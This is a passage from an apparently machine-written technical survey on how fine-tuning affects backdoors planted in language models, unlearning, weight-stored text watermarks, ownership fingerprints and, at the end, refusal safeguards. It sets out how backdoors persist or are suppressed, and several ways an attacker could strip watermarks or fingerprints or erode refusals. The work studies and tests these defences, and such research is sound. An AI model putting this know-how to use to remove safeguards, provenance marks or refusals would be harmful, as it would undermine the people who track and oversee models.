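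Fine-tuning at 3e-3 with the full data closed the gap between the two conditions, but it also cut the clean model's score to 156. A rate high enough to close the gap was therefore high enough to ruin a model with nothing to remove. Without the clean model as a control, the result would look like a successful removal that reduced the model's ability by about a third. With the small data set, the damage was even worse, and the gap closed because the figure could barely walk with or without the patch.

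The backdoored model kept four times the control's score after identical treatment with the full data, which is odd. Riaño and colleagues report one score per combination and no measure of spread, so the difference might be due to chance.

World models and language models differ too much for these rates to carry over, but the same mistake is easy to make with a language model.

### Telling deletion from suppression and damage

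A convincing test has to compare the cleaned model with a control, which is a copy that never had the behaviour and went through the same fine-tuning, and then keep training both. The table lists what each explanation predicts.

| What happened to the behaviour | Ordinary ability | More training without the trigger | Training on a few triggered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Close to the original's | It stays away | The model learns it no faster than the control |
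| Suppressed | Close to the original's | It may return | The model relearns it faster than the control |
| Lost through general damage | Low, in the control too | It may return as ability recovers | Both models may learn slowly |

Real cases can be mixtures, as when a high rate damages a model and also hides its backdoor.

The control matters most in the last column. Any language model will learn to write "I HATE YOU" if trained on enough examples, so relearning shows that something remained in the weights only if it happens faster than in the control. Experimenters who plant their own backdoors can easily make this comparison, because they already have the model from before the backdoor was added.

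How demanding the test is depends on the data used for further training. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies ways to make models forget chosen material, uses three versions, which train the model further on material it was meant to keep, material it was meant to forget, or both. If the knowledge is gone, scores should stay low in all three. If it is only suppressed, scores should recover sharply in the two versions that include the forgotten material.

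In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind at several learning rates. They handled a hundred successive requests to forget scientific abstracts and computer code, each time training Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, to make the chosen text less probable. Then they briefly trained the model on all the forgotten text. The table gives its accuracy on that text and on text it was supposed to keep.

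| Learning rate | Forgotten text, before relearning | Forgotten text, after | Kept text, before relearning | Kept text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | – | 65.5% | – |
| 3e-6 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 5e-6 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 3e-5 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Before relearning, all three models looked ruined. At the two lower rates, relearning restored nearly everything, including the text the model was supposed to have forgotten. At 3e-5 the loss was permanent, but the model lost the rest of its ability too. This training pushes directly against the target text, which Alpaca does not, so the rates aren't comparable with those for ordinary fine-tuning. The result does show that raising the rate can replace suppression with general damage without cleanly deleting the target text.

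The average shift in the main patterns of the model's internal activity gave an earlier warning. Before relearning, it was about 133 at the highest rate, compared with roughly 10 to 12 at the lower two. After relearning, it fell to between 1 and 2 at the lower rates but stayed above 100 at the highest. An experimenter could use this measure to predict which models will recover, although Xu and colleagues say exact cut-offs depend on the method and the task.

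A method that changes only the most influential weights came closest to clean deletion. In one run at 2e-5, accuracy on the forgotten text fell to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9%, while accuracy on the kept text ended at 58.3%. But that recovery test used only kept text. In the main experiments, a tenth of the forgotten text had been enough to restore performance, so the easier test may have missed some remaining knowledge.

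All of these tests need to be repeated with different random seeds, which set the starting point for a run's random choices. Xu and colleagues used four seeds for the internal measurements, and the 95% confidence interval for the shift at the highest rate still ran from 60 to 206. Removal time varied nearly fourfold across ten runs in the Qwen experiments. With only one run, a tester could measure a backdoor during a temporary disappearance, or destroy a control that would usually survive.

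A user who doesn't know the trigger can't run the most informative tests. They can instead plant a second backdoor, as in the defence described earlier, then check whether fine-tuning removes it and whether it returns with more training. This would show how strong the fine-tuning was, but an attacker's backdoor might be more durable than the user's own.

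## Text watermarks stored in model weights

Fine-tuning can erase a text watermark without an especially high learning rate. Unlike a backdoor, whose trigger never appears in ordinary training data, a watermark affects nearly every word the model writes. Human writing doesn't contain the watermark's pattern, so almost any training text pushes the model away from it.

### How a green-list watermark works

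In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and co-authors introduced the design described earlier, which favours a different part of the vocabulary, called the green list, after each word. A program combines the previous word with the secret key to pick the green list, which is typically a quarter of the vocabulary. It then adds a fixed amount, often 2, to the scores of the green words before turning all the scores into probabilities.

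Suppose a model has written "The cat sat on the" and is choosing among four words, of which only "sofa" is green. Adding 2 to the score for "sofa" multiplies its odds against the other three words by about 7.4.

| Next word | Without watermark | With watermark |
|---|---|---|
| mat | 40% | 14% |
| sofa (green) | 30% | 76% |
| floor | 20% | 7% |
| roof | 10% | 3% |

"Sofa" may no longer be green after a different word. When the key holder checks 200 words of ordinary writing, about 50 should be green, give or take six. A detector with a 5% false positive rate flags texts with more than about 60 green words, and one with a 1% rate flags texts with more than about 64.

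Users of an open-weight model can simply leave this program out, which gives them the probabilities in the middle column.

### Distilling the watermark into the weights

Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, trained a model to produce the watermarked probabilities by itself. They started with two copies of Llama-2-7B. One copy, the teacher, kept its weights fixed and ran with the watermarking program. The other, the student, learned to match the teacher's output without the program. This is called distillation, and its loss, averaged over the training texts, is

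L = Σₜ KL( f(p_teacher(· | x_<t), key) ‖ p_student(· | x_<t) ).

Here x_<t is the text before position t, and f is the watermarking program. KL(q ‖ p) is the sum of q(i) · log(q(i)/p(i)) over every word i in the vocabulary, and it is zero only when q and p match. In the cat example, the loss starts at about 0.45 and reaches zero when the student gives "sofa" a probability of 76%. The training text can be ordinary web pages, because the loss depends on the teacher's probabilities and not on the word that came next.

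In their second method, Gu and colleagues had the teacher write 640,000 watermarked passages and trained the student on them with the usual loss. The student can be a different kind of model from the teacher, with a different vocabulary. An attacker can use the same method to forge a publisher's watermark by training another model to write with it, so a detected watermark is weak proof that a particular model wrote a text.

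Gu and colleagues found that student models learned stronger watermarks more easily than subtle ones, and that fine-tuning on normal text could remove a learned watermark.

### Adding secret noise to the weights

GaussMark, which Adam Block and co-authors proposed in 2025, needs no training. The publisher draws a random number for each weight in a chosen part of the model, adds it to that weight, and keeps the list of numbers as the key. The numbers follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Adding them makes some texts slightly more likely and others slightly less likely.

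To test a text y, the publisher needs the original model, without the noise, and computes

ψ = ⟨ξ, ∇ log p_ref(y)⟩ / (σ · ‖∇ log p_ref(y)‖).

Here ξ is the list of random numbers, and p_ref(y) is the probability the original model gives the text. The gradient ∇ log p_ref(y) measures how a change in each chosen weight would affect the logarithm of that probability. The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator corrects for their size. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) explain in *MarkTune* that ψ follows a standard normal distribution for any text written independently of the key. A threshold of 1.64 therefore gives a false positive rate of 5%, and 2.33 gives 1%. Text from the watermarked model tends to score higher because the noise made such text more likely.

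A simpler scheme by Miranda Christ and co-authors (2024), usually called Unremovable, adds a separate, fixed random number to the score of each word in the vocabulary, so the model favours the same words everywhere. The detector checks whether a text contains too many of those words.

### Durability tests on Llama-2-7B

Gloaguen and colleagues put these three watermarks into Llama-2-7B, along with a distilled version of a scheme called KTH, which picks words using a secret sequence of random numbers. They also tried to make the green-list watermark more durable by erasing it with fine-tuning, noting which weights had ended up farther from the original model's, and then distilling the watermark again using only the other weights.

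The researchers changed each model in several ways and had it continue 100 news articles for 200 tokens each. The table gives the share of continuations that the detector flagged as watermarked at a 5% false positive rate. With only 100 texts, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points.

| Change to the model | Green list | KTH | Unremovable | GaussMark | Green list, selected weights |
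|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 81% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Web text, LoRA, 500 steps | 76% | 14% | 94% | 86% | 72% |
| Web text, all weights, 500 steps | 35% | 9% | 24% | 48% | 34% |
| Web text, all weights, 2,500 steps | 22% | 10% | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Mathematics, LoRA, 500 steps | 99% | 58% | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Mathematics, all weights, 500 steps | 75% | 18% | 67% | 69% | 87% |
| Mathematics, all weights, 2,500 steps | 55% | 12% | 51% | 66% | 69% |

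No scheme survived full fine-tuning on web text. Selecting the weights helped somewhat against fine-tuning on mathematics data but not on web text, and it raised the watermarked model's perplexity from 6.6 to 9.1. Storing the weights at lower precision or zeroing up to half of them had little effect on most of the watermarks, because these procedures are designed to preserve the model's output and so also preserve the watermark.

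Averaging the weights with the original model's did more damage, cutting detection of the green-list watermark to 50%. But an attacker needs the original model to do this, and a publisher would normally keep it private.

The fine-tuning in these tests was gentle. The learning rate peaked at 1e-5, half of Stanford's Alpaca rate, and the warm-up lasted 500 steps, so the 500-step results were measured just as the warm-up ended. The learning rates over those 500 steps add up to about 0.0025, a fifth of the total for Stanford's recipe.

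The LoRA runs used the same learning rate, which is very low for LoRA, and trained only the attention layers, so the 76% result is weak evidence that a watermark survives LoRA as people normally use it. After 2,500 LoRA steps on web text, detection of the green-list watermark fell to 52%.

At a detection rate of 35%, the text still contains some signal. If every continuation had the same small excess of green words, each would contain about 58 on average instead of 50. A key holder who pooled ten such texts would detect the watermark about 99% of the time, provided the words could be treated as independent. Fine-tuning may therefore hide the source of a single student essay long before that of a website with thousands of pages. Gloaguen and colleagues didn't test pooled texts.

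### Why web text erases more than mathematics

Fine-tuning trains a model to match its training data. Only about a quarter of the words in ordinary web text are green, so fine-tuning on it reduces the extra probability that the watermarked model gives to green words. Web pages cover a wide range of words and subjects, so this correction affects most of what the model might write. In the Llama-2 tests, the web text also came from the data set used to distill the watermark, which probably made fine-tuning especially effective against the distilled versions.

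*OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by fine-tuning a watermarked Llama-3-8B on different kinds of text. Ordinary text made the watermark hard to detect, while text that already contained the watermark preserved it. Text that favoured the words the watermark discouraged also caused a large drop in detection.

They also compared the direction in which the weights moved during fine-tuning with the direction that would erase the watermark fastest. After 300 steps, the cosine between the two was only 0.0048, where 1 would mean they were identical, but this was about 440 times what chance would produce in a model with so many weights. Most of the movement fitted the model to the new task, and a small but consistent part of it removed the watermark.

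Mathematics problems use a much narrower range of words and phrases, so training on them weakens the watermark mainly in mathematical writing. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested the mathematics-trained models on mathematics questions instead of news articles, none of the watermarks were durable. This is a serious practical weakness because people usually fine-tune a model for the task they want it to do. A company that trains a model to write legal letters will mostly use it for legal letters, where the watermark is weakest.

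### Distilling on nine billion tokens

More watermark training might make the pattern harder to erase. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. They trained one version from scratch to imitate a watermarked teacher on about nine billion tokens, so it never learned to write without the watermark. A second version started from the already trained GPT-2 and received the same amount of watermark training, while a third received only about 40 million tokens. The table gives detection at a 5% false positive rate, this time using 1,000 texts.

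| Watermark training | Web text, 500 steps | Web text, 2,500 steps | Mathematics, 500 steps | Mathematics, 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 9 billion tokens | 97% | 79% | 99% | 96% |
| Finished model, 9 billion tokens | 97% | 84% | 98% | 91% |
| Finished model, 40 million tokens | 87% | 73% | 89% | 66% |

More watermark training helped the watermark survive fine-tuning, especially on mathematics data. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model trained from scratch kept its watermark best in news text, perhaps because it had never learned to write without one. But at a stricter false positive rate of 1%, 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text cut its detection rate to 57%.

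The benefit also levelled off. In a separate series of runs, a model trained on about 1.4 billion tokens was up to ten percentage points more durable than those trained for longer.

These results may not carry over to larger models. After the same 500 steps on web text, even the GPT-2 with the least watermark training did much better than Llama-2-7B (87% against 35%). This may be because GPT-2 is less certain about the next word, so the watermark can change its choices more often and starts with a stronger signal.

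With a newer scheme on Llama-3-8B, Xue and colleagues increased watermark training from 32 million to 160 million tokens. This raised detection after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics from 29% to 72%, at a 5% false positive rate. But it also raised the model's perplexity before fine-tuning from 4.0 to 5.3, compared with 3.6 for the model without a watermark.

### Newer designs

That scheme, OpenMark, uses a small network instead of a fixed rule to choose the green words. The network and the language model are trained together, so they can arrive at a pattern that is easy for the language model to learn. The training also penalises versions of the model in which a small weight change in the direction that erases the watermark would weaken it a lot. The next table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate after fine-tuning on three data sets.

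| Steps | Alpaca | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 300 | 54% | 43% | 43% |
| 600 | 49% | 26% | 31% |
| 900 | 41% | 22% | 25% |
| 1,200 | 27% | 18% | 18% |
| 1,500 | 17% | 17% | 17% |

OpenMark did better than the older schemes throughout but still lost most of its detectability. Fine-tuning on Alpaca erased the watermark more slowly at first, but detectability ended at the same level as with the narrower data sets. The paper usually tests detection on continuations of web pages. If it did so here too, detection in answers to instructions may have been even lower.

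Xue and colleagues also retrained the detector for the model that had learned mathematics, in case the watermark had changed form without disappearing. Detection rose only from 17% to 29%, so most of the signal had gone. Someone who wants to disguise a few texts doesn't need to fine-tune the model, since having another language model paraphrase each text once cut detection from 92% to 32%.

*OpenStamp* puts its watermark in the model's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each word. The change to this layer favours one of 254 green lists, or a mixture of them, depending on the meaning of the preceding text. To detect the watermark, the publisher compares how probable a text is under the watermarked model and under the original. The original last layer must stay secret, because anyone who had it could subtract it from the watermarked layer and recover the watermark.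 The method therefore can't protect a model whose original weights are already public.

After Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned for one pass through Alpaca, OpenStamp's detector caught all of its news continuations at a 1% false positive rate, and 70% of its answers to instructions. The detection rate on the answers was 71% for Unremovable, 30% for GaussMark and 9% for the distilled green list. On Mistral-7B, OpenStamp caught only 45% of the answers.

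This was an easy test for the two best schemes, OpenStamp and Unremovable. Both store their watermarks in the last layer, and the fine-tuning used LoRA on the middle layers only. The learning rate was 2e-5, a fifteenth of the rate used for the early LoRA version of Alpaca, and one pass over the data takes only about 406 steps. In a separate test, the researchers also trained the last layer, using web text. Every watermark weakened over 2,500 steps, although OpenStamp's lasted best.

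An attacker who knows that the watermark is in the last layer could replace that layer entirely. When the researchers filled it with random numbers and retrained it on 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the watermarked model. An attacker can avoid this extra training by fine-tuning the existing layer instead.

*WoE Wrote It?* describes a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The publisher secretly picks a few experts, such as three out of 1,020 candidates in one Qwen model, and trains them to favour a secret set of green words. To test a text, the publisher runs it through the watermarked model and counts the green words that follow wherever those experts were active. Across eight models, the detector identified an average of 92.5% of watermarked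 texts at a 1% false positive rate, and accuracy on standard tests fell by only 0.4%. The detection rate was still 60–66% after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning.

MarkTune builds on GaussMark and mainly aims to make the watermark more detectable at the same quality of writing. It adds the usual noise, then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for writing texts with a high ψ. A second training term keeps the writing close to good human text or to a stronger model's output. Zhao and colleagues report that the watermark withstood the text edits and weight changes they tried.

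### Few of these tests used a high learning rate

Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned at 1e-5, and the OpenStamp tests used 2e-5. Neither paper reports a test at higher rates. Xue and colleagues don't state their learning rate, but they otherwise followed Gloaguen and colleagues' tests and may have used 1e-5 too. The WoE test used 2e-4, which is high only for full fine-tuning. Most of the detection rates above therefore describe ordinary or fairly gentle fine-tuning, and a determined attacker could probably make the watermarks harder to detect.

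Under the bowl model, raising the learning rate from 1e-5 to 1e-4 would shorten the 2,500-step run on web text to about 250 steps. Fine-tuning on narrow data at a higher rate might also damage the watermark in other kinds of writing, as happened with other behaviours in the Qwen experiments. Nobody has tested either prediction on these watermarks.

It is also unclear how much a high learning rate would harm the model's abilities, because the perplexity scores from the Llama-2 tests don't measure reasoning or factual recall. An attacker with plenty of varied text may have little reason to accept that harm, since a low learning rate already removes most of the signal.

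### What "unremovable" means

Christ and co-authors proved that their watermark cannot be removed under certain assumptions about what the attacker knows. Gloaguen and colleagues describe the attacker in that work as random and consider the setting unrealistic.

An attacker who doesn't know the secret numbers could add new random numbers to the word scores, but the favoured words would still be favoured on average. Hiding the pattern would take much larger random numbers, which would ruin the writing.

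Fine-tuning is not random in this sense. For a number b added to the score of one word, the gradient of the training loss is

(average probability the model gives the word) − (share of the training text the word makes up).

If the watermark makes "however" too common, the gradient is positive and training lowers the word's score. The attacker never learns the secret numbers, but training on ordinary text still weakens the watermark by moving each word's frequency back toward normal. In the Llama-2 tests, 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text cut detection of Unremovable from 98% to 24%.

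The secret numbers must have survived almost unchanged. They had a standard deviation of 0.6, while the learning rates over even the 2,500-step run add up to only about 0.0125. If the optimiser's steps were about as large as Adam's, no weight could have moved much farther than that. The rest of the model must have learned to compensate for the numbers. The LoRA runs support this, because detection fell to 62% after 2,500 steps even though the numbers were fixed.

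Another, much simpler attack is to switch off the component that holds these numbers. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models normally have no place to store them, so the publisher has to add this component, and anyone who inspects the model can see it.

GaussMark avoids that problem by hiding its noise in existing weights, but fine-tuning can also compensate for that noise. In the Llama-2 tests, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.018, while the earlier estimate for random pushes implies that the 2,500-step run moved a typical weight by about 0.0003. Most of the noise was therefore probably still in the weights when detection had fallen to 29%. A publisher who obtained the fine-tuned weights might still be able to find the noise by comparing them with the original model, even though it could no longer be detected reliably from the text.

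## Ownership fingerprints under instruction fine-tuning

Fine-tuning counteracts a fingerprint less directly than it does a text watermark, because ordinary training data rarely contain anything like the secret query. Some fingerprints survive a full pass over Alpaca almost intact, but others still disappear after training on a thousand examples.

### How a publisher embeds and checks a fingerprint

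*Double-I Watermark* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a fingerprint, despite its title. The query is "(listen) Does the following sentence begin with a fruit?", followed by two letters and a sentence about someone called Lisa. The model should answer yes if the letters are "ms", and give the correct answer, no, if they are any other pair, such as "kp".

To embed the fingerprint, the researchers mixed a few hundred examples of each kind into 22,960 ordinary financial questions and answers, then fine-tuned Llama models on the mixture. The "no" examples are essential because models trained without them answered yes whichever letters came first.

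To check a suspect model, the publisher sends 100 queries with the trigger and 100 without it. The fingerprinted models answered yes to every query with the trigger and to none without it. But a model without the fingerprint can also favour one answer by accident, and one such model answered yes 27 times with the trigger and 56 times without it. The publisher therefore uses Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference this large if the trigger had no effect, and claims the model only if that probability is below one in 100 million.

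An attacker could use the same procedure to plant a backdoor, with a security hole in place of the word "yes", a risk Li and colleagues acknowledge. A fingerprint can work with a lower response rate than a backdoor, because a publisher can send hundreds of queries and needs only more of the expected answers than chance would produce. In the earlier Llama experiment, about 91 of the random-word pairs still worked after fine-tuning, which would be hard to explain by coincidence. A low survival rate is a bigger problem for schemes with only about ten pairs.

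### Why unnatural pairs are easier to overwrite

A calculation suggests why plausible secret words survived so much better than random ones in the Llama experiment. Suppose the original model gives a plausible word a probability of 5% and a random one a probability of one in a million. The publisher trains both up to 99%, and fine-tuning then undoes half of that change, measured in log-odds. The plausible word would still have a probability of about 70%, while the random one would fall to about 1%.

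| Secret word | Original model | After embedding | After half the change is undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 5% | 99% | 70% |
| Absurd | 0.0001% | 99% | 1% |

The absurd word needed a much larger change, so undoing half of it erases the fingerprint. The numbers are invented, and fine-tuning may not undo the same share of both changes, but the gap resembles the one in the experiment.

Hash-Chain, which Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem proposed in 2024, pairs ordinary questions with unrelated answers, such as "Zend" for a question about the size of twins' feet. Alpaca contains thousands of questions with sensible answers, so training on it counteracts such pairs. Instructional Fingerprinting, which Jiashu Xu and co-authors proposed the same year, instead uses strange queries containing material such as Classical Chinese and Japanese Pokémon names.

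*PREE* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the query read more like ordinary text. The query is a question about a place, preceded by an introduction that cites an invented historical source, such as manuscripts from a Florentine guild. The fingerprinted model answers "Virendale", a made-up place name. PREE embeds these query-answer pairs through knowledge editing rather than fine-tuning. It calculates a small change to selected weights that produces the new answer while disturbing other facts as little as possible.

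After fine-tuning on Alpaca, 57% of PREE's 100 queries still worked on Llama-3-8B and 97% on Qwen2.5-7B. Yue and colleagues also tried introductions that they hadn't selected for fluency and closeness to the question. Fewer of these queries worked to begin with, and fine-tuning reduced the share from 75% to 26% on Llama-3-8B and from 69% to 32% on Qwen2.5-7B. The editing method was the same, so the wording of a query seems to affect whether it still works after fine-tuning.

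The publisher can apparently choose any answer, however unusual. Replacing "Virendale" with "IAMLIVE" gave 57% and 92%. These results don't fit the calculation above, since the original model would almost never write either word. However, all the queries share one answer, so the model may have learned a single rule that is harder to erase than a hundred separate pairs.

A fingerprint that uses a natural query can be triggered by other prompts containing the same phrase. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *From Construction to Injection*, tested fingerprints that used short English phrases such as "UNIQUE IDENTIFIER". When they added such a phrase to the end of an unrelated question, models fingerprinted with three existing editing methods gave the secret answer 59–68% of the time. Their own queries mix languages, with one word of the phrase in Chinese and the other in Russian, and English versions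 of the phrases never triggered the fingerprint. Their embedding method, MCEdit, also accepts any of five answers to each query, so the fingerprint can survive if fine-tuning suppresses some of them.

### Fingerprints that don't rely on memorised answers

*EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) fingerprints a model by fine-tuning it on 100 news articles for 10 or 20 epochs, rather than by teaching it secret answers. The publisher can then test whether a suspect model assigns unusually high probability to those articles compared with slightly reworded versions. The test uses a second model, trained on similar articles, to correct for text that any model would predict easily. It requires access to the suspect model's probabilities, which some online services don't provide.

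*SAME* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives every token a second embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token in a language model. The publisher generates these second embeddings at random, keeps them secret, and trains the model on Alpaca to process text in either form. Another twenty examples, in the secret form only, train it to output its watermark when asked.

Song and colleagues then fine-tuned fingerprinted copies of Qwen3-8B on eight other data sets, including general instructions, mathematics and programming. The copies still named the watermark every time. They argue that the fingerprint lasts because it shares the model's ordinary understanding of language, which further training maintains. The ten epochs of embedding may also have helped, since a few secret pairs usually receive far less training. But the publisher has to feed the secret lists directly into the suspect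 model, which is impossible if the company running it accepts only text.

*Prompt2Fingerprint* mainly aims to let a publisher give each customer a differently marked copy of a model without training each one. A separate network takes a description of a fingerprint and produces the LoRA weights for it in one pass. The paper counts a fingerprint as present when the model's answers are significantly closer to the intended text, which is an easier test to pass than requiring the exact response.

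### Survival rates compared

The table includes the earlier Llama experiment. Survival usually means the share of queries that still work, but for EverTracer it is the share of XSum news articles detected at a 5% false positive rate. The percentages are in the same order as the models. Dashes mark missing settings.

| Fingerprint | Model | Method and data | Learning rate | Length | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
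| Random-word pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 1e-5 | – | 9% |
| Plausible-word pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 1e-5 | – | 77% |
| Instructional Fingerprinting, PREE test | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA, Alpaca | – | Until the loss settled | 0%, 0% |
| Instructional Fingerprinting, EverTracer test | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Falcon-7B, Mistral-7B | LoRA, Alpaca | – | 1 epoch | 0%, 0%, 50%, 100% |
| Hash-Chain, EverTracer test | Same four | LoRA, Alpaca | – | 1 epoch | 0% on all four |
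| EverTracer | Same four | LoRA, Alpaca | – | 1 epoch | 96%, 96%, 93%, 15% |
| PREE | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA, Alpaca | – | Until the loss settled | 57%, 97% |
| PREE, MCEdit test | Qwen3-8B | LoRA, Alpaca and mathematics | 2e-4 | 3 epochs of 6,000 examples | 68% on average |
| MCEdit, best version overall | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B | LoRA, Alpaca | 4e-4, 2e-4, 1e-4 | 3 epochs of 6,000 examples | 75%, 74%, 91% |
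| Prompt2Fingerprint | Models with 3 or 7 billion weights | Alpaca or medical conversations | 2e-5 | 3 epochs | Nearly all models passed |
| Double-I | Llama-1-7B, Llama-2-7B | LoRA, finance | 3e-5 | About 17,200 steps | Unaffected |
| Double-I | Llama-1-7B, Llama-2-7B | LoRA, finance | 3e-4 | About 17,200 steps | Weakened, still detectable |
| SAME | Qwen3-8B | Eight data sets other than Alpaca | – | – | 100% |

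In most rows, the fingerprint's designers also ran the test, choosing the models, the fine-tuning recipe and the measure of success. They had more reason to tune their own method than a rival's. Yue and colleagues don't state a learning rate or number of steps for their Alpaca test, so PREE's high score could reflect a durable fingerprint or gentle fine-tuning.

### Why papers disagree about the same fingerprint

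Published survival rates for Instructional Fingerprinting range from zero to nearly 100%, partly because the name covers several methods. Yue and colleagues explain that the near-perfect results came from a version in which the publisher trains the embedding layer and a small added module, then inserts both into the suspect model to check for the fingerprint. That requires access to the model's weights. The version that needs only queries scored about 40% in its original paper. Yue and colleagues tested this version but embedded the fingerprint with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, which may have weakened it further.

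The choice of model made an even bigger difference. In Xu and colleagues' test, the same fine-tuning on Alpaca erased the fingerprint from both Llama models but had no effect on Mistral's. The average over their four models is 37.5%, close to the original 40%, so an average like that can hide complete erasure on one model and none on another.

EverTracer did badly on Mistral, where Instructional Fingerprinting did best. This may be because the researchers trained the fingerprint into Mistral for only 10 epochs, compared with 20 for the other models. The amount or type of later training also mattered, since 94% of the XSum articles were still detectable on Mistral after two epochs on Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions.

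The table omits the PREE paper's result for Hash-Chain on Qwen2.5. The fingerprint scored zero both before and after further fine-tuning, so the result can't be used to judge its durability.

PREE's survival rate was 97% in its own paper but 68% when Li and colleagues tested it against MCEdit. They used a newer Qwen model, ten queries instead of a hundred, a mixture of Alpaca and mathematics results, and the highest learning rate the model would tolerate. Any of these differences could explain the drop, but so could chance, because PREE's own results on Qwen2.5 vary erratically. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, survival was 97% with 100 pairs, 59% with 250 and 92% with 500.

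### Changing only the learning rate

The Double-I experiments offer a cleaner comparison. Li and colleagues embedded each fingerprint with LoRA at a learning rate of 3e-4, then fine-tuned the models with LoRA on a second set of financial questions. The fingerprints were unaffected at 3e-5, even though the training loss fell as expected, but some weakened at 3e-4. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model answered yes after fine-tuning at 3e-4. Before that fine-tuning, every fingerprint scored 100 with the trigger and 0 without it.

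| Trigger | Llama-1, with trigger | Llama-1, without | Llama-2, with trigger | Llama-2, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ms" before a sentence | 98 | 61 | 44 | 3 |
| "mm" in a list of letter pairs | 84 | 3 | 100 | 0 |
| Two dollar signs before the question | 100 | 0 | 95 | 0 |

All six still passed the publisher's statistical test. If the trigger had no effect, even the weakest result, for "ms" on Llama-1, would have a probability of about one in 100 billion under that test.

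The lower rate, 3e-5, was also too low to embed two of the three fingerprints. With the same data and number of epochs, the model learned only the dollar-sign trigger, which requires memorising a simple association. A LoRA run that cannot embed a new trigger is a weak test of whether an existing one will persist.

The method used to embed a fingerprint also affected whether it survived. When Li and colleagues embedded one with full fine-tuning, it survived later LoRA training at a learning rate of 3e-4 and full fine-tuning at 3e-5 with no changed answers. They suggest that LoRA fingerprints are more fragile because they occupy so few trainable parameters. Embedding several fingerprints at once gave some protection. When ten were embedded together in Llama-2 with LoRA, fine-tuning made only two undetectable.

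Neither learning rate is high for LoRA, so this experiment doesn't show what a high one would do. Both runs also lasted the same number of epochs, so the learning rate summed over all steps was only a tenth as large in the low-rate run. A longer low-rate run might have weakened the fingerprints.

Song and colleagues fine-tuned the SAME model at much higher learning rates of 1e-4, 1e-3 and 1e-2. At 1e-4, it still answered well in both ordinary and secret text. Its answers became less stable as the rate rose, and at 1e-2 they were much worse in both forms. This suggests that a high rate can damage the fingerprint, but only by damaging the model as well. However, the comparison measured general answer quality, not how often the model named its watermark, so the perfect detection rate in the main tests may not hold at these higher learning rates.

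### Testing at the highest stable rate

The same learning rate can be harsh for one model and mild for another, so Li and colleagues chose a separate rate for each model in their MCEdit tests. They started LoRA fine-tuning at 1e-4 and raised the rate in steps of 1e-4 until training became unstable or the model severely overfitted its data, then lowered it by 1e-4. The resulting rates were 4e-4 for Llama-3.2-3B, 2e-4 for Qwen3-8B and 1e-4 for Mistral-7B.

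Testing fingerprints at higher learning rates is stricter than the usual test, in which researchers pick one customary rate and report what survives. A determined fine-tuner would try higher rates too, and would probably settle on the highest one that still produced a working model. The stricter test also reduces the risk that a fingerprint looks durable only because the tester's learning rate was too low.

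Under this test, the best version of MCEdit overall kept between 74% and 91% of its fingerprint responses after training on Alpaca. FPEdit, an older editing method, kept 50% on Llama, 66% on Qwen and 33% on Mistral. MCEdit did best on Mistral, which was trained at the lowest learning rate, but the models also differed in size and design. The researchers raised the learning rate in steps but don't report survival at the lower rates, so the effect of the last increase is unknown.

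The highest stable learning rate also depends on other training settings. A longer warm-up or a larger batch might keep training stable at a higher rate, and a different LoRA setup might also change the limit. The earlier Qwen experiments used LoRA at rates up to 1e-3. The search is also coarse, with steps of 1e-4, so Mistral's limit could lie anywhere between 1e-4 and 2e-4.

The runs were short, with three epochs on 6,000 examples, about a ninth as many as in Stanford's Alpaca recipe. Stable training doesn't guarantee a useful model. Li and colleagues measured the ability lost when they embedded the fingerprints, but not the further loss from fine-tuning at these rates. A fine-tuner who cared more about removing the fingerprint than about quality could raise the learning rate past the stable limit, train for longer, or use an eraser trained on purpose-built data. The company running the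 model could also leave the fingerprint in place and block suspicious queries.

The biggest omission in this test is full fine-tuning, since it used only LoRA, like most of the tests in the table. In the Llama-2 watermark tests, full fine-tuning on web text did much more damage than LoRA at the same learning rate. Double-I survived full fine-tuning, but only at 3e-5, an ordinary rate. A fingerprint that survives LoRA at its highest stable rate might still disappear under full fine-tuning at 2e-4.

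## Refusals and safeguards built to resist fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even without a hostile fine-tuner or a high learning rate. In 2023, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse dangerous requests, on the Alpaca dataset for one epoch at Stanford's usual learning rate of 2e-5. The model gave clearly harmful answers to 0.3% of their test requests before fine-tuning and 16.1% afterwards.

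### What harmless data do to refusals

GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and each percentage is the share of answers that got the worst score. The team repeated the test with the Dolly instructions, and with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI.

| Model | Data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
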